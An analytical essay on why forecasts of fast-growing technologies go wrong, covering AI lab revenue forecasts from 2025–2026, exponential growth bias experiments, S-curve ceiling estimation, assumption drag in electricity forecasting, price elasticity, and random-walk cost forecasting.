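Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers who spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together paying nine times as much, even after counting those who left. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. If both figures applied to the same period, new customers would have added only a further 1.6-fold increase or so. Someone who predicted the number of customers correctly but assumed constant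 spending per customer would have missed most of the growth. With mobile phones, by contrast, the number of subscribers rose greatly while each paid less.

Anthropic's revenue forecasts became accurate when it made them only weeks ahead. It expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and made $11.6 billion (+0.1). Its profit forecast for the same quarter was further off. It projected an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment Pulse, but made $974 million. Revenue and costs are both much larger than profit, so a small percentage error in revenue can cause a large percentage error in profit.

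### Forecasts that were too high

Forlini reports that OpenAI finished November 2026 with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. This implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, a log error of −0.3. The report that Forlini cites attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that the company was meeting its objectives and described a "vertical wall of demand".

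OpenAI may nevertheless beat its forecast from the start of the year, which according to gu-log was roughly 2.2-fold growth in 2026. Its run rate was about $21 billion in January. Wheatley reports growth of 77% during the third quarter, which implies a run rate of about $28 billion at the end of June and $50 billion at the end of September. If the run rate stays flat until the end of December, revenue for the year would be about $34 billion, 2.6 to 2.8 times the 2025 total (+0.2 to +0.4). OpenAI had apparently raised its expectations during the summer's rapid growth, just before growth stopped.

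Competition explains part of the shortfall. Forlini mentions new models from Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's success with business customers. A laboratory can miss its target while total AI use keeps growing. But Anthropic's growth also slowed, from about 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Its run rate had already reached $65 billion in July, and third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year, so there was little growth within the quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to competitors', mentions claims that use falls in the summer, and expects faster growth in the fourth quarter.

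OpenAI and Anthropic both underestimated their costs. Each spent more on cloud servers than it had expected and so missed its own forecast for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Muppidi, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, reports that OpenAI raised its revenue projections for the next five years even as its server costs grew faster than its revenue. It now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A laboratory that underestimates demand can also underestimate its costs, because it has to buy the extra computing power at short notice.

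Anthropic's margins then improved a great deal. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports. Its long-range profit forecast was therefore too pessimistic. In the summer of 2025 it had told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028, but it made its first quarterly operating profit in 2026. (It has warned that later quarters may not be profitable.)

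### Why counts of use can mislead

A company that runs out of computing power cannot serve everyone who wants its product, so its recorded use is lower than demand. Suppose a forecaster expects demand for 150 units of computing, but demand turns out to be 200 and the supplier has only 100. The forecast is too high compared with recorded use (−0.6) but too low compared with demand (+0.4). Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that the shortage had driven it to partner with its rival Elon Musk for more capacity.

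Rationing also distorts growth rates. When new machines arrive, waiting customers start using the service at once, so recorded use jumps even though demand may not have changed. A forecaster who extrapolates from the jump will overestimate growth. During a shortage, revenue is a little more reliable than use because the supplier can give its scarce capacity to the customers who pay most, but revenue can then rise while many users get less. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing power tripled, so a forecast based on that spending alone would have been far too low (+1.6).

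Token counts can also mislead in the other direction, because they depend on the number of tokens used per task as well as the number of tasks. A service might handle a million tasks a month at 1,000 tokens each, and a year later handle two million at 10,000 tokens each because its new model reasons at length before it answers. Its token count would have grown 20-fold while the number of tasks only doubled. A forecaster who correctly predicted the doubling would have a log error of +3.3 if scored on tokens.

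AI agents inflate the count further. In a simple design, the model reads everything written so far before each new step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-step task makes the model read 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 55,000. A 20-step task takes 210,000. Doubling the length of the task therefore nearly quadruples the reading. (Some systems shorten or store the earlier text to reduce the cost.)

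Which count to use depends on the question. Every token requires computing hardware, whatever its purpose, so token counts are a sensible basis for forecasting demand for chips. They are a much weaker guide to how many people use AI or how much work it does for them. They can also understate progress, because a better model may complete the same task in fewer steps.

### Log errors and horizons

The table gives revenue and run rates in billions of dollars. The outcomes for 2026 assume that both companies' revenue stays flat through the end of the year, and OpenAI's revenue for 2025 is the estimate calculated above. The two rows on repeated growth show the forecasts that simple extrapolation of Epoch AI's combined figures would have given.

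| Forecast | For | Forecast | Outcome | Horizon | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest OpenAI staff bet, November 2022 | ChatGPT users in first week | 100,000 | over 1 million | 1 week | over +3.3 |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue, 2023 | 0.2 | at least 0.4 | 1 year | at least +1.0 |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue, 2024 | 1 | 3.7 | 2 years | +1.9 |
| OpenAI insiders, early 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | 4 | about 12 | 2 years | +1.6 |
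| OpenAI goal for 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | 13 | about 12 | 1 year | about 0 |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | Run rate, end of 2025 | 20 | 21 | months | +0.1 |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | Revenue growth, 2026 | 2.2-fold | 2.6- to 2.8-fold | 1 year | +0.2 to +0.4 |
| OpenAI internal target, 2026 | Run rate, November 2026 | 62 | 50 | months | −0.3 |
| Anthropic base case, early 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1 year | +1.1 |
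| Anthropic optimistic case, early 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1 year | +0.3 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Revenue growth, 2026 | 4-fold | 11-fold | 1 year | +1.4 |
| Top of Anthropic's planning range | Revenue growth, 2026 | 10-fold | 11-fold | 1 year | +0.1 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 10.9 | 11.6 | weeks | +0.1 |
| Growth of 2024 repeated | Combined run rate, start of 2026 | 20 | 30 | 1 year | +0.6 |
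| Growth of 2025 repeated | Combined run rate, August 2026 | 79 | 105 | 7 months | +0.4 |

Two of Anthropic's one-year forecasts, the base case for 2025 (+1.1) and fourfold growth for 2026 (+1.4), were further off than any of the mobile subscriber forecasts, whose errors were below +0.5 a year. But the mobile market was growing far more slowly, by about 50% a year in most of those periods. At Anthropic's pace, growth that comes three or four months earlier than expected can make a forecast too low by half.

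## How people misjudge compound growth

Most of the low forecasts described so far were of quantities that grew exponentially, and people estimate such growth badly by intuition. They tend to picture it as a straight line, rising by the same amount every year. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines this exponential growth bias as the "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Many experiments have found the bias, but most participants were not insiders forecasting their own industry.

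### The pollution experiment

William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people an index of air pollution for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148), as numbers or as a graph, and asked some of them to predict the level five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so it would reach about 22,000. Adding the last year's rise of 93 five more times gives 613. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. An estimate of a tenth of the correct answer has a log error of +3.3, which is worse than Motorola's 1991 forecast (+2.9).

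Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula, which *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* restates. If a series multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as though it multiplied by about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so people would expect it to grow by at most about 22% a year instead of 172%, and to reach about 400.

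This experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Air pollution is unlikely to rise 150-fold in five years, so a participant who expected it to level off may have been reasoning sensibly about pollution rather than failing at arithmetic. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the study "seriously flawed" and warns that researchers cite it increasingly often. The formula may also be wrong. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) reanalysed a later experiment and found that a polynomial, a curve that rises like the square or cube of time, fitted people's answers better. If so, the growth rate people imagine falls the further ahead they look.

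### Compound interest

Compound interest is a better test because the account actually grows at the stated rate. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff asked 569 American adults to value accounts and paid them for accuracy. Participants had a week and could use any tool. In one question, $100 grew at 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but someone who adds $10 each period would answer $300.

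Levy and Tasoff measure the bias with one parameter, α. When something grows at a constant rate i for n periods, a person with a given α expects it to multiply by

(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α)in

At α = 1 the second term disappears and the formula gives correct compounding. At α = 0 it reduces to 1 + in, which adds up the growth without compounding. In between, it is as if part of the interest compounded at a reduced rate and the rest earned no further interest.

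At 60% a year for five years, the true growth is 1.6^5, or about 10.5-fold. Someone who only adds expects 1 + 5 × 0.6, or 4-fold. Someone halfway between (α = 0.5) expects 1.3^5 + 0.5 × 3, or about 5.2-fold, which is half the true figure. The error grows quickly with the horizon:

| Years at 60% growth | Truth (α = 1) | Halfway (α = 0.5) | Adding only (α = 0) | Log error, halfway | Log error, adding only |
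|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 110 | 16.8 | 7.0 | +2.7 | +4.0 |

The formula predicts no error after one period, because nothing has compounded yet. This fits the experiment, in which about three quarters of participants correctly calculated growth over a single period. The older formula wrongly predicts that people underestimate growth even after one period.

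A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were fully correct. The median was 0.53. Someone with that α would expect 60% annual growth over five years to produce about a 5.4-fold increase. Education and age made no difference. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median of 0.96, though they may have been better at such questions anyway. Levy and Tasoff note that the stakes were low and that the errors are modest when growth is slow. At 5% growth for 20 periods, even someone who ignores compounding entirely gives an estimate only 25% too low. New technologies grow much faster than savings accounts, so the bias can cause larger errors.

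The bias also goes along with worse finances. In the 296 cases with financial records, an unbiased person had 55–90% more assets than a fully biased one with similar income, age and education. Stango and Zinman had earlier used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983, which asked people what they would repay on a loan and what interest rate that implied. About 98% underestimated the rate. Households with larger errors borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice. But the measure relied on a single question that required several steps of arithmetic, with no payment for a correct answer, so it picked up other mistakes too. Neither study proves that the bias caused the differences in wealth.

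### COVID-19

In March 2020, as the coronavirus was spreading exponentially, Lammers and colleagues tested the bias in three online experiments with members of the American public. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which repeated the design with political science students, reports that the American participants saw the virus's growth as largely linear.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same growth to one group as a daily percentage and to another as a doubling time. Each question had 102 to 116 answers. The correct answers match an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and grows for 30 days. The last two rows of the table are about how many cases slowing the spread would prevent.

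| What participants were told | Correct answer | Median answer | Share too low | Log error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% | +1.4 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% | −0.2 |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% | +6.1 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% | +2.0 |
| Slows from 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% | +6.8 |
| Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% | +3.6 |

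People did worst when they had to judge the effect of a change in the growth rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a similar experiment, in which most participants estimated fewer avoided cases than the difference between their own two estimates of total cases. A manager who compares a fast-growth scenario with a slow one by intuition could likewise greatly underestimate the gap between them.

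### What reduces the bias

Doubling times helped people a great deal in Schonger and Sele's experiment, raising the median answer 17-fold for the faster outbreak. Levy and Tasoff's formula explains little of this. It allows for the length of the period, but for someone with α = 0.5, switching from 30 daily steps to ten doublings raises the expected growth only from 43-fold to 63-fold. Doubling times probably help mainly because people can do the doublings in their heads.

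Logarithmic charts, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, also help people judge exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 charts of an epidemic. They greatly underestimated growth on ordinary axes, especially when the epidemic was well advanced, but were nearly accurate on logarithmic ones.

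Inverting the series is another remedy. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising. For mobile phones, this would mean counting inhabitants per phone instead of phones per inhabitant. Giving people more data points did not help.

The evidence on instruction is mixed. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues reminded some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other participants' did. The doubling time may account for part of this effect. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 people a graph of how $100 grows, with an adjustable time span, but they did no better than the 384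 people without it. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people the graph could have helped were already using their own tools.

### Whether it explains insiders' errors

Professional forecasters use spreadsheets, which compound correctly, so the bias can enter only through their judgement, when they choose the growth rate, decide how long it will last or reject a result because it looks absurd. Suppose a planner has seen growth of 60% a year. The spreadsheet gives 10.5-fold growth over five years, but the planner intuitively expects 5.2-fold. The planner can get the smaller number by lowering the rate to 39%, or by keeping 60% for three years and then cutting it to 13%. Either change would look to colleagues like ordinary caution about an S-curve.

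The cause of a low forecast therefore can't be inferred from the forecast alone. The world had 11 million mobile subscribers in 1990, and the number grew about 52% a year until 2000. Someone with an α of 0.37 would have expected that growth rate to produce 100 million subscribers, which was Motorola's forecast. But correctly compounding growth of 25% a year gives the same number, and a forecaster might have chosen that rate because they believed, for example, that few people would pay for a mobile phone.

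Forecasts for one year ahead are a better test, since there is little compounding to neglect. At the start of 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the large cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow about 20%, and it grew 66%, or about 13.5% a quarter. Analysts who knew this rate but added it four times instead of compounding it would still have expected 54%. The bias can therefore explain a log error of only about 0.1, and theirs was +0.47. They must have started from too low a growth rate, as Ericsson did in its 2017 forecast of mobile traffic.

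AI companies' revenue grows so fast that the bias could matter even within a year. Anthropic's revenue is on course to grow about 11-fold in 2026, or 22% a month. Someone who added up the monthly rates instead of compounding them would expect 3.7-fold growth, close to the fourfold that Anthropic forecast. The match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's growth had slowed in the second half of 2025, and a forecaster who expected it to keep slowing could have reached the same number while compounding correctly.

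Mathematical training does not seem to prevent the bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, notes that the bias occurs even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment with graphs, found no difference between groups with more and less mathematical education before an exercise meant to reduce the bias, but the group with more education learned more from the exercise. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overrate their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. None of these papers studied professional forecasters, who make such calculations regularly and have colleagues to check them.

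Professionals have also made the opposite error and assumed growth rates that were too high, as in the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days and the Chinese estimate of mobile traffic in 2025. A tendency to underestimate compound growth cannot explain why forecasters choose such rates, but it may explain why others accept them. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold in four years. Someone who instead adds the starting amount every 100 days would expect 16-fold growth, which sounds possible. The same person could accept a rate that is far too high because they underestimate the resulting total, and reject a correct forecast because its total looks too large.

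## How forecasting models go wrong on young technologies

Even a forecaster who compounds growth correctly has little data for estimating how far a young technology will grow and who will buy it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extend a technology's past trend into the future. It found that growth curves such as the S-curve remain popular, but forecasters have not agreed on a best method.

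### The unknown ceiling

S-curves with very different ceilings look almost the same at first, so a small error in an early count can greatly change the calculated ceiling. Three exact counts are enough to calculate the three unknowns in the S-curve formula, which are the ceiling, the starting constant and the growth rate. For example, a curve that starts at 1, nearly doubles in its first year and has a ceiling of 1,000 gives counts of 1.998, 3.988 and 7.944 after one, two and three years. The correct ceiling can be calculated from these counts, but if the third is 4% too low, the result is about 47. If it is 4% too high, the growth rate seems to be rising and no S-curve fits. Errors of this size occur in good data. ITU's first count of the world's mobile subscribers in 1999 was about 4% too low. A forecaster who accepts the low ceilings but discards the cases where no curve fits will tend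 to underestimate ceilings.

More counts help, but not as much as one might hope. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, studied the Bass model, a version of the S-curve that market forecasters often use. It assumes that some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others copy people who already have it. The number of new adopters in a period is

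(p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number who have already adopted, M is the ceiling, p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. With a ceiling of 1,000, 100 adopters so far, p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the model gives (0.01 + 0.4 × 100/1,000) × 900 = 45 new adopters in the next period. If p is zero, the model becomes the ordinary S-curve.

Researchers who fitted this model had noticed that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data, implying that the market had little room left to grow. Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to 12 innovations, adding later data step by step. When the number of adopters rose 10%, the estimated ceiling rose about 5% on average and the estimate of imitation fell about 10%.

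They then simulated markets that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. So the estimates can drift even when the model is right, because the data are too thin to pin down all its unknowns. The drift is worse when the data are noisy or few, or when the market is still far from its ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and the estimated strength of imitation 30% too high. A forecaster with such estimates expects the market to fill up faster and stop growing sooner than it will.

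A ceiling that is 20% too low gives a log error of only +0.3, though, and Motorola's 1991 forecast of mobile subscribers had an error of +2.9. Most of an error that large must have another cause, such as a ceiling that rises because prices fall or the product improves. Van den Bulte and Lilien mention population growth, economic conditions, marketing and differences between customers as other reasons the estimated ceiling might rise over time. But when they made the model more flexible to allow for such factors, its estimates for six innovations drifted more, because it had more unknowns to estimate from the same data.

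The estimated ceiling can also fall as more data come in. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* examined 12 sets of adoption data and simulated data, and found this decline when adoption had a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model assumes. A fitted ceiling can therefore be too low or too high, so a forecaster can't correct it by adding 20%.

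Forecasts are safer when the ceiling on adoption is estimated from something other than the growth data. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes how the California Energy Commission did this in the 1970s. Home air conditioning had spread through the Sacramento valley since the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household had it. The commission correctly concluded that electricity demand would grow more slowly. The forecast could still have failed if people had built bigger houses or cooled them more, much as mobile subscriptions passed one per person when people began to hold several.

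Some forecasters ignored known limits on growth. The share of America's energy used to generate electricity had grown 2.6% a year for decades, and in the 1960s an analyst named Starr extended the trend to 50% by 2000. At that rate the share would exceed 100% after 2027, which is impossible. The actual share in 2000 was 33%, so the forecast had a log error of −0.6.

### Assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He coined the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it. Even careful forecasters can do this, because when growth suddenly slows, they can't tell whether the slowdown is temporary or a new trend. If they treat it as temporary and it turns out to be a trend, their next few forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

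American electricity companies went through this after 1973, when oil prices jumped. Planners had been used to growth of 5–7% a year or more, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government research centre. The companies sent their ten-year forecasts to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body responsible for keeping the grid reliable, which published a summary every year from 1974. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, report that these forecasts turned out too high and that the companies lowered the expected growth rate every year. The figures below, which NREL published, show the yearly growth they expected over the following decade:

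| Forecast issued | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 21% |
| 1992 | 2.0% | 22% |

For five years in a row, from 1978 to 1982, the companies cut their forecast by between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. Anyone could have predicted the next cut from the previous ones. If forecasters use all the information they have, their revisions should go up about as often as down, so a run of cuts is a sign of assumption drag. (Microsoft's repeated postponements of the end of its data-centre shortage formed a similar run.)

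The companies had reasons to wait. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, an appraisal of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that they did not expect the economy to slow down. It also suggests that they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. In each year of weak demand, they could have expected demand to recover the next year.

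Government forecasts of total energy use also changed too little. Craig and colleagues report that the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put American energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, assuming it would keep growing 3.6% a year. Actual use was 103 exajoules, a log error of −1.0. By 1975 Dupree, one of the forecasters, had lowered the estimate to 172 exajoules to allow for higher prices and new government policies, but this removed only 30% of the eventual error. Combining the original forecast with Starr's 50% share for electricity would have given about 100 exajoules of energy needed for electricity in 2000, three times the actual figure of about 34.

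A forecast can also look good because two errors cancel out. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future predicted American energy use for the following decades. Its figure for 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because growth was faster than it expected in the 1960s and much slower after the 1973 oil embargo. Its middle forecast for 2000 was 37% too high.

Complicated models didn't prevent such errors. Craig and colleagues cite a study of electricity companies' forecasts between 1972 and 1982, which found that statistical models of the economy did no better than simple extrapolation and judgement. They also describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute in Austria, used a hand calculator to reproduce the results of the institute's multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly. The results followed from a few assumptions the researchers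 had put into the model. If one of those assumptions is out of date, the rest of the model can't correct it.

Around 1990 the electricity companies' forecasts erred in the other direction. NREL says the companies raised their forecast growth rates because demand had exceeded their predictions. In 2004, *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* in Public Utilities Fortnightly compared NERC's forecasts of growth in peak summer demand since 1983 with actual growth and argued that the forecasts had been consistently too low. A reader objected in *Letters to the Editor* that the comparison was unfair because the forecasts assume average temperatures, while actual peaks depend on how hot the summer was. The objection matters most for single years, since hot and cool summers should largely cancel out over two decades.

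Later, growth in electricity use stalled. The planning director at PJM, a large American grid operator, told Utility Dive that use had become much less closely tied to economic growth. New England's grid operator forecast that annual use would fall 0.6% a year over the following decade, because of solar panels and better efficiency.

Data centres are accelerating electricity demand again, according to the energy consultancy E3 (2025), though it considers the pace and duration of the growth uncertain. E3 says traditional forecasting does not suit this demand because it comes from large individual projects that can appear or vanish quickly. Forecasters may underestimate it if they rely on 15 years of flat demand, or overestimate it if they count every announced project.

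Some assumptions persist because the forecaster's rules require them. The EIA's rules, for example, required it to assume that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule. Readers who know the rule can allow for it, but people who quote the resulting scenario as a prediction will repeat the error every time.

The climate scientist Andrew Dessler writes that almost no one foresaw the exponential fall in the price of solar power since the late 2000s, yet the cost of solar modules had been falling for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that modules cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 the cost had fallen about 10% a year. A forecast made in 1980 that assumed a constant cost would have been too high by a factor of about 27 in 2013.

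### Customers who appear when the price falls

A wrong price leads to a wrong forecast of demand, and how wrong depends on how strongly customers respond. Economists measure this by price elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the quantity people buy, so total spending stays the same. If it is 0.5, halving the price raises the quantity by 41% and spending falls. If it is 1.5, the quantity rises 2.8-fold and spending rises too. In general,

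new quantity / old quantity = (old price / new price)^elasticity

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of hard disks fell about 44% a year and the cost of DRAM (the memory chips in computers) fell about 36%. The table applies the formula to both technologies and to solar modules over five years. The elasticities are illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes that sellers pass the whole fall in cost on to customers.

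| Technology | Price after 5 years (start = 100) | Quantity, elasticity 0.5 | Quantity, elasticity 1 | Quantity, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 5.5 | 4.3-fold | 18-fold | 77-fold |
| DRAM | 10.5 | 3.1-fold | 9.5-fold | 29-fold |
| Solar modules | 61 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold |

With an elasticity of 1, a forecaster who ignored the fall in hard disk prices would have a log error of +4.2 after five years, or +0.84 a year, almost twice the yearly error of the worst mobile subscriber forecast. The same mistake with solar modules would produce an error of only +0.14 a year. Ignoring price is therefore a serious mistake for technologies that get cheaper very quickly, but tolerable for most others, at least over a few years.

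A forecast can get the price right and still get demand wrong, because elasticity can change as the price falls. Suppose that a million companies would pay $1,000 for a device, and 50 million households would pay at most $100. If the price falls from $1,000 to $500 to $250 over three years, nobody new buys the device. The sales data would show an elasticity of zero, and so would a survey of existing customers, because the households aren't customers yet. When the price reaches $100, the market grows 51-fold, and a forecast based on the earlier sales would have a base-2 log error of +5.7. American mobile phones followed a milder version of this pattern, in which business people bought most of the early phones and personal users joined them later.

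However, the sales data don't show how many such households exist. A forecaster who assumes there are 50 million may be as wrong as one who assumes there are none, as the forecasts for telepoint, a cordless phone service, showed.

Changes in price also explain less than the formula suggests. Between 1990 and 1999, the world's mobile subscribers increased 43-fold while annual revenue per subscriber fell by a factor of about 2.5. If lower bills had caused all the growth, the elasticity would have been about 4, meaning that halving the price would have increased subscribers 16-fold. Much of the growth probably came from other changes, such as cheaper handsets, wider coverage and new networks. An elasticity estimated from those years would have included their effects, and a forecaster who used it later would have expected far too much growth from further price cuts.

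Forecasts of energy use had the same problem, but it made them too high. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast American energy use in 2000 with a model based on prices. Craig and colleagues point out that the oil and electricity prices in the forecast turned out to be about right, but its figure of 168 exajoules was more than 60% too high. Later researchers found that forecasts of this kind, made in 1980, match actual energy use in 2000 only if energy prices are several times higher than they were. They blamed the models for not representing how technology changes. Energy use per dollar of output fell as machines became more efficient, and a model with a fixed relationship between price and use could reproduce that fall only with a price rise that never happened.

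### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond collected their cost data to test an alternative to expert judgement. They don't want to replace experts, but they note that experts share the same information, copy one another and may have an interest in the outcome, and that their past accuracy is hard to check. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

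Their method needs nothing but past costs. It works with the natural logarithm of the cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost and μ is the drift. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. To estimate the drift from the last m years, the forecaster subtracts the first value of y from the last and divides by m. If the cost fell from 100 to 50 in five years, the drift is ln(0.5)/5 = −0.139, and the forecast for five years later is 25. The costs in the years between don't affect the forecast, though they show how large the shocks are.

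The more common method fits a straight line to all the points and extends it. This treats an unusually cheap year as a temporary deviation from the line, whereas a random walk treats it as a permanent change and starts the forecast from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

The main advantage of the method is that it also gives the size of the likely error. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock, the typical error after τ years is

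s × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that add up over time. The second comes from having estimated the drift from a limited number of years, which matters more and more as the forecast looks further ahead. With five years of data, the typical error is 3.2 times s after five years and 10 times s after 20 years. With 33 years of data it is 2.4 and 5.7 times s. (When s itself has to be estimated from a few years, the errors are larger still.)

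To test this, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead from each past date, using only the previous five years of changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancel out more slowly than independent ones would. After they allowed for this correlation, the formula matched the errors well across horizons. But they had chosen the strength of the correlation to fit the errors, which gave 0.63, while a direct average from the individual technologies was only 0.25.

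The table applies their corrected formula to solar modules, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. It uses their estimates of a 10% yearly fall in price and a yearly shock of 0.15.

| Year | Middle forecast, $ per watt | Typical error, as a factor | Typical log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 1.2 | ±0.2 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 1.6 | ±0.7 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 2.1 | ±1.0 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 2.8 | ±1.5 |

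The 95% range for the cost of solar modules in 2030 runs from about $0.02 to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. They note that experts who gave their own ranges for the cost of solar electricity were often more confident. Craig and colleagues found that energy forecasters in 1950–1980 also systematically underestimated how uncertain their forecasts were.

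The selection of technologies for the test favours the method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would later qualify. Farmer and Lafond say, however, that their basic results do not depend on which data they include. Even among the remaining 53, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast at horizons of more than about 11 years. Of these 53, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware, so the test is weaker evidence about computing than about plastics.

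The errors were also larger for technologies that improved faster. On average, s rose by about 0.08 for every extra 0.1 of yearly improvement. So the technologies whose growth surprises people most also have the costs that are hardest to predict.

Forecasting adoption from cost also requires an estimate of how demand responds to price. If demand has an elasticity of 1.5, any log error in the price forecast becomes 1.5 times as large in the quantity forecast, and an error in the elasticity adds to it. Mallinson's 2011 forecast of mobile data in effect assumed an elasticity of 1 to take this step, and it came close.

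One can also apply the random walk directly to a technology's use, and two cases from earlier sections show how it would have performed. For American Internet traffic, growth from 1990 to 1996 gives a forecast of about 196,000 terabytes for December 2000, six to ten times the actual 20,000–35,000. But growth had varied so much that s was about 0.8 (assuming equal growth within 1990–94 and within 1995–96), and the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 8 after four years. The method would therefore have shown that an error this large was possible. Anyone planning a fibre network who saw that range would have had no good reason to rely on a single figure.

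Mobile subscribers had grown much more steadily, from 11 million in 1990 to 91 million in 1995 by ITU's later count. Continuing that growth for another five years gives 753 million in 2000, close to the actual total of just over 725 million. Yearly growth was between 44% and 65%, so s, the year-to-year variation in growth, was around 0.05–0.07 and the typical forecast error was 17–25%. All five of the 1995 forecasts that Kelly collected were far below the range implied by that error.

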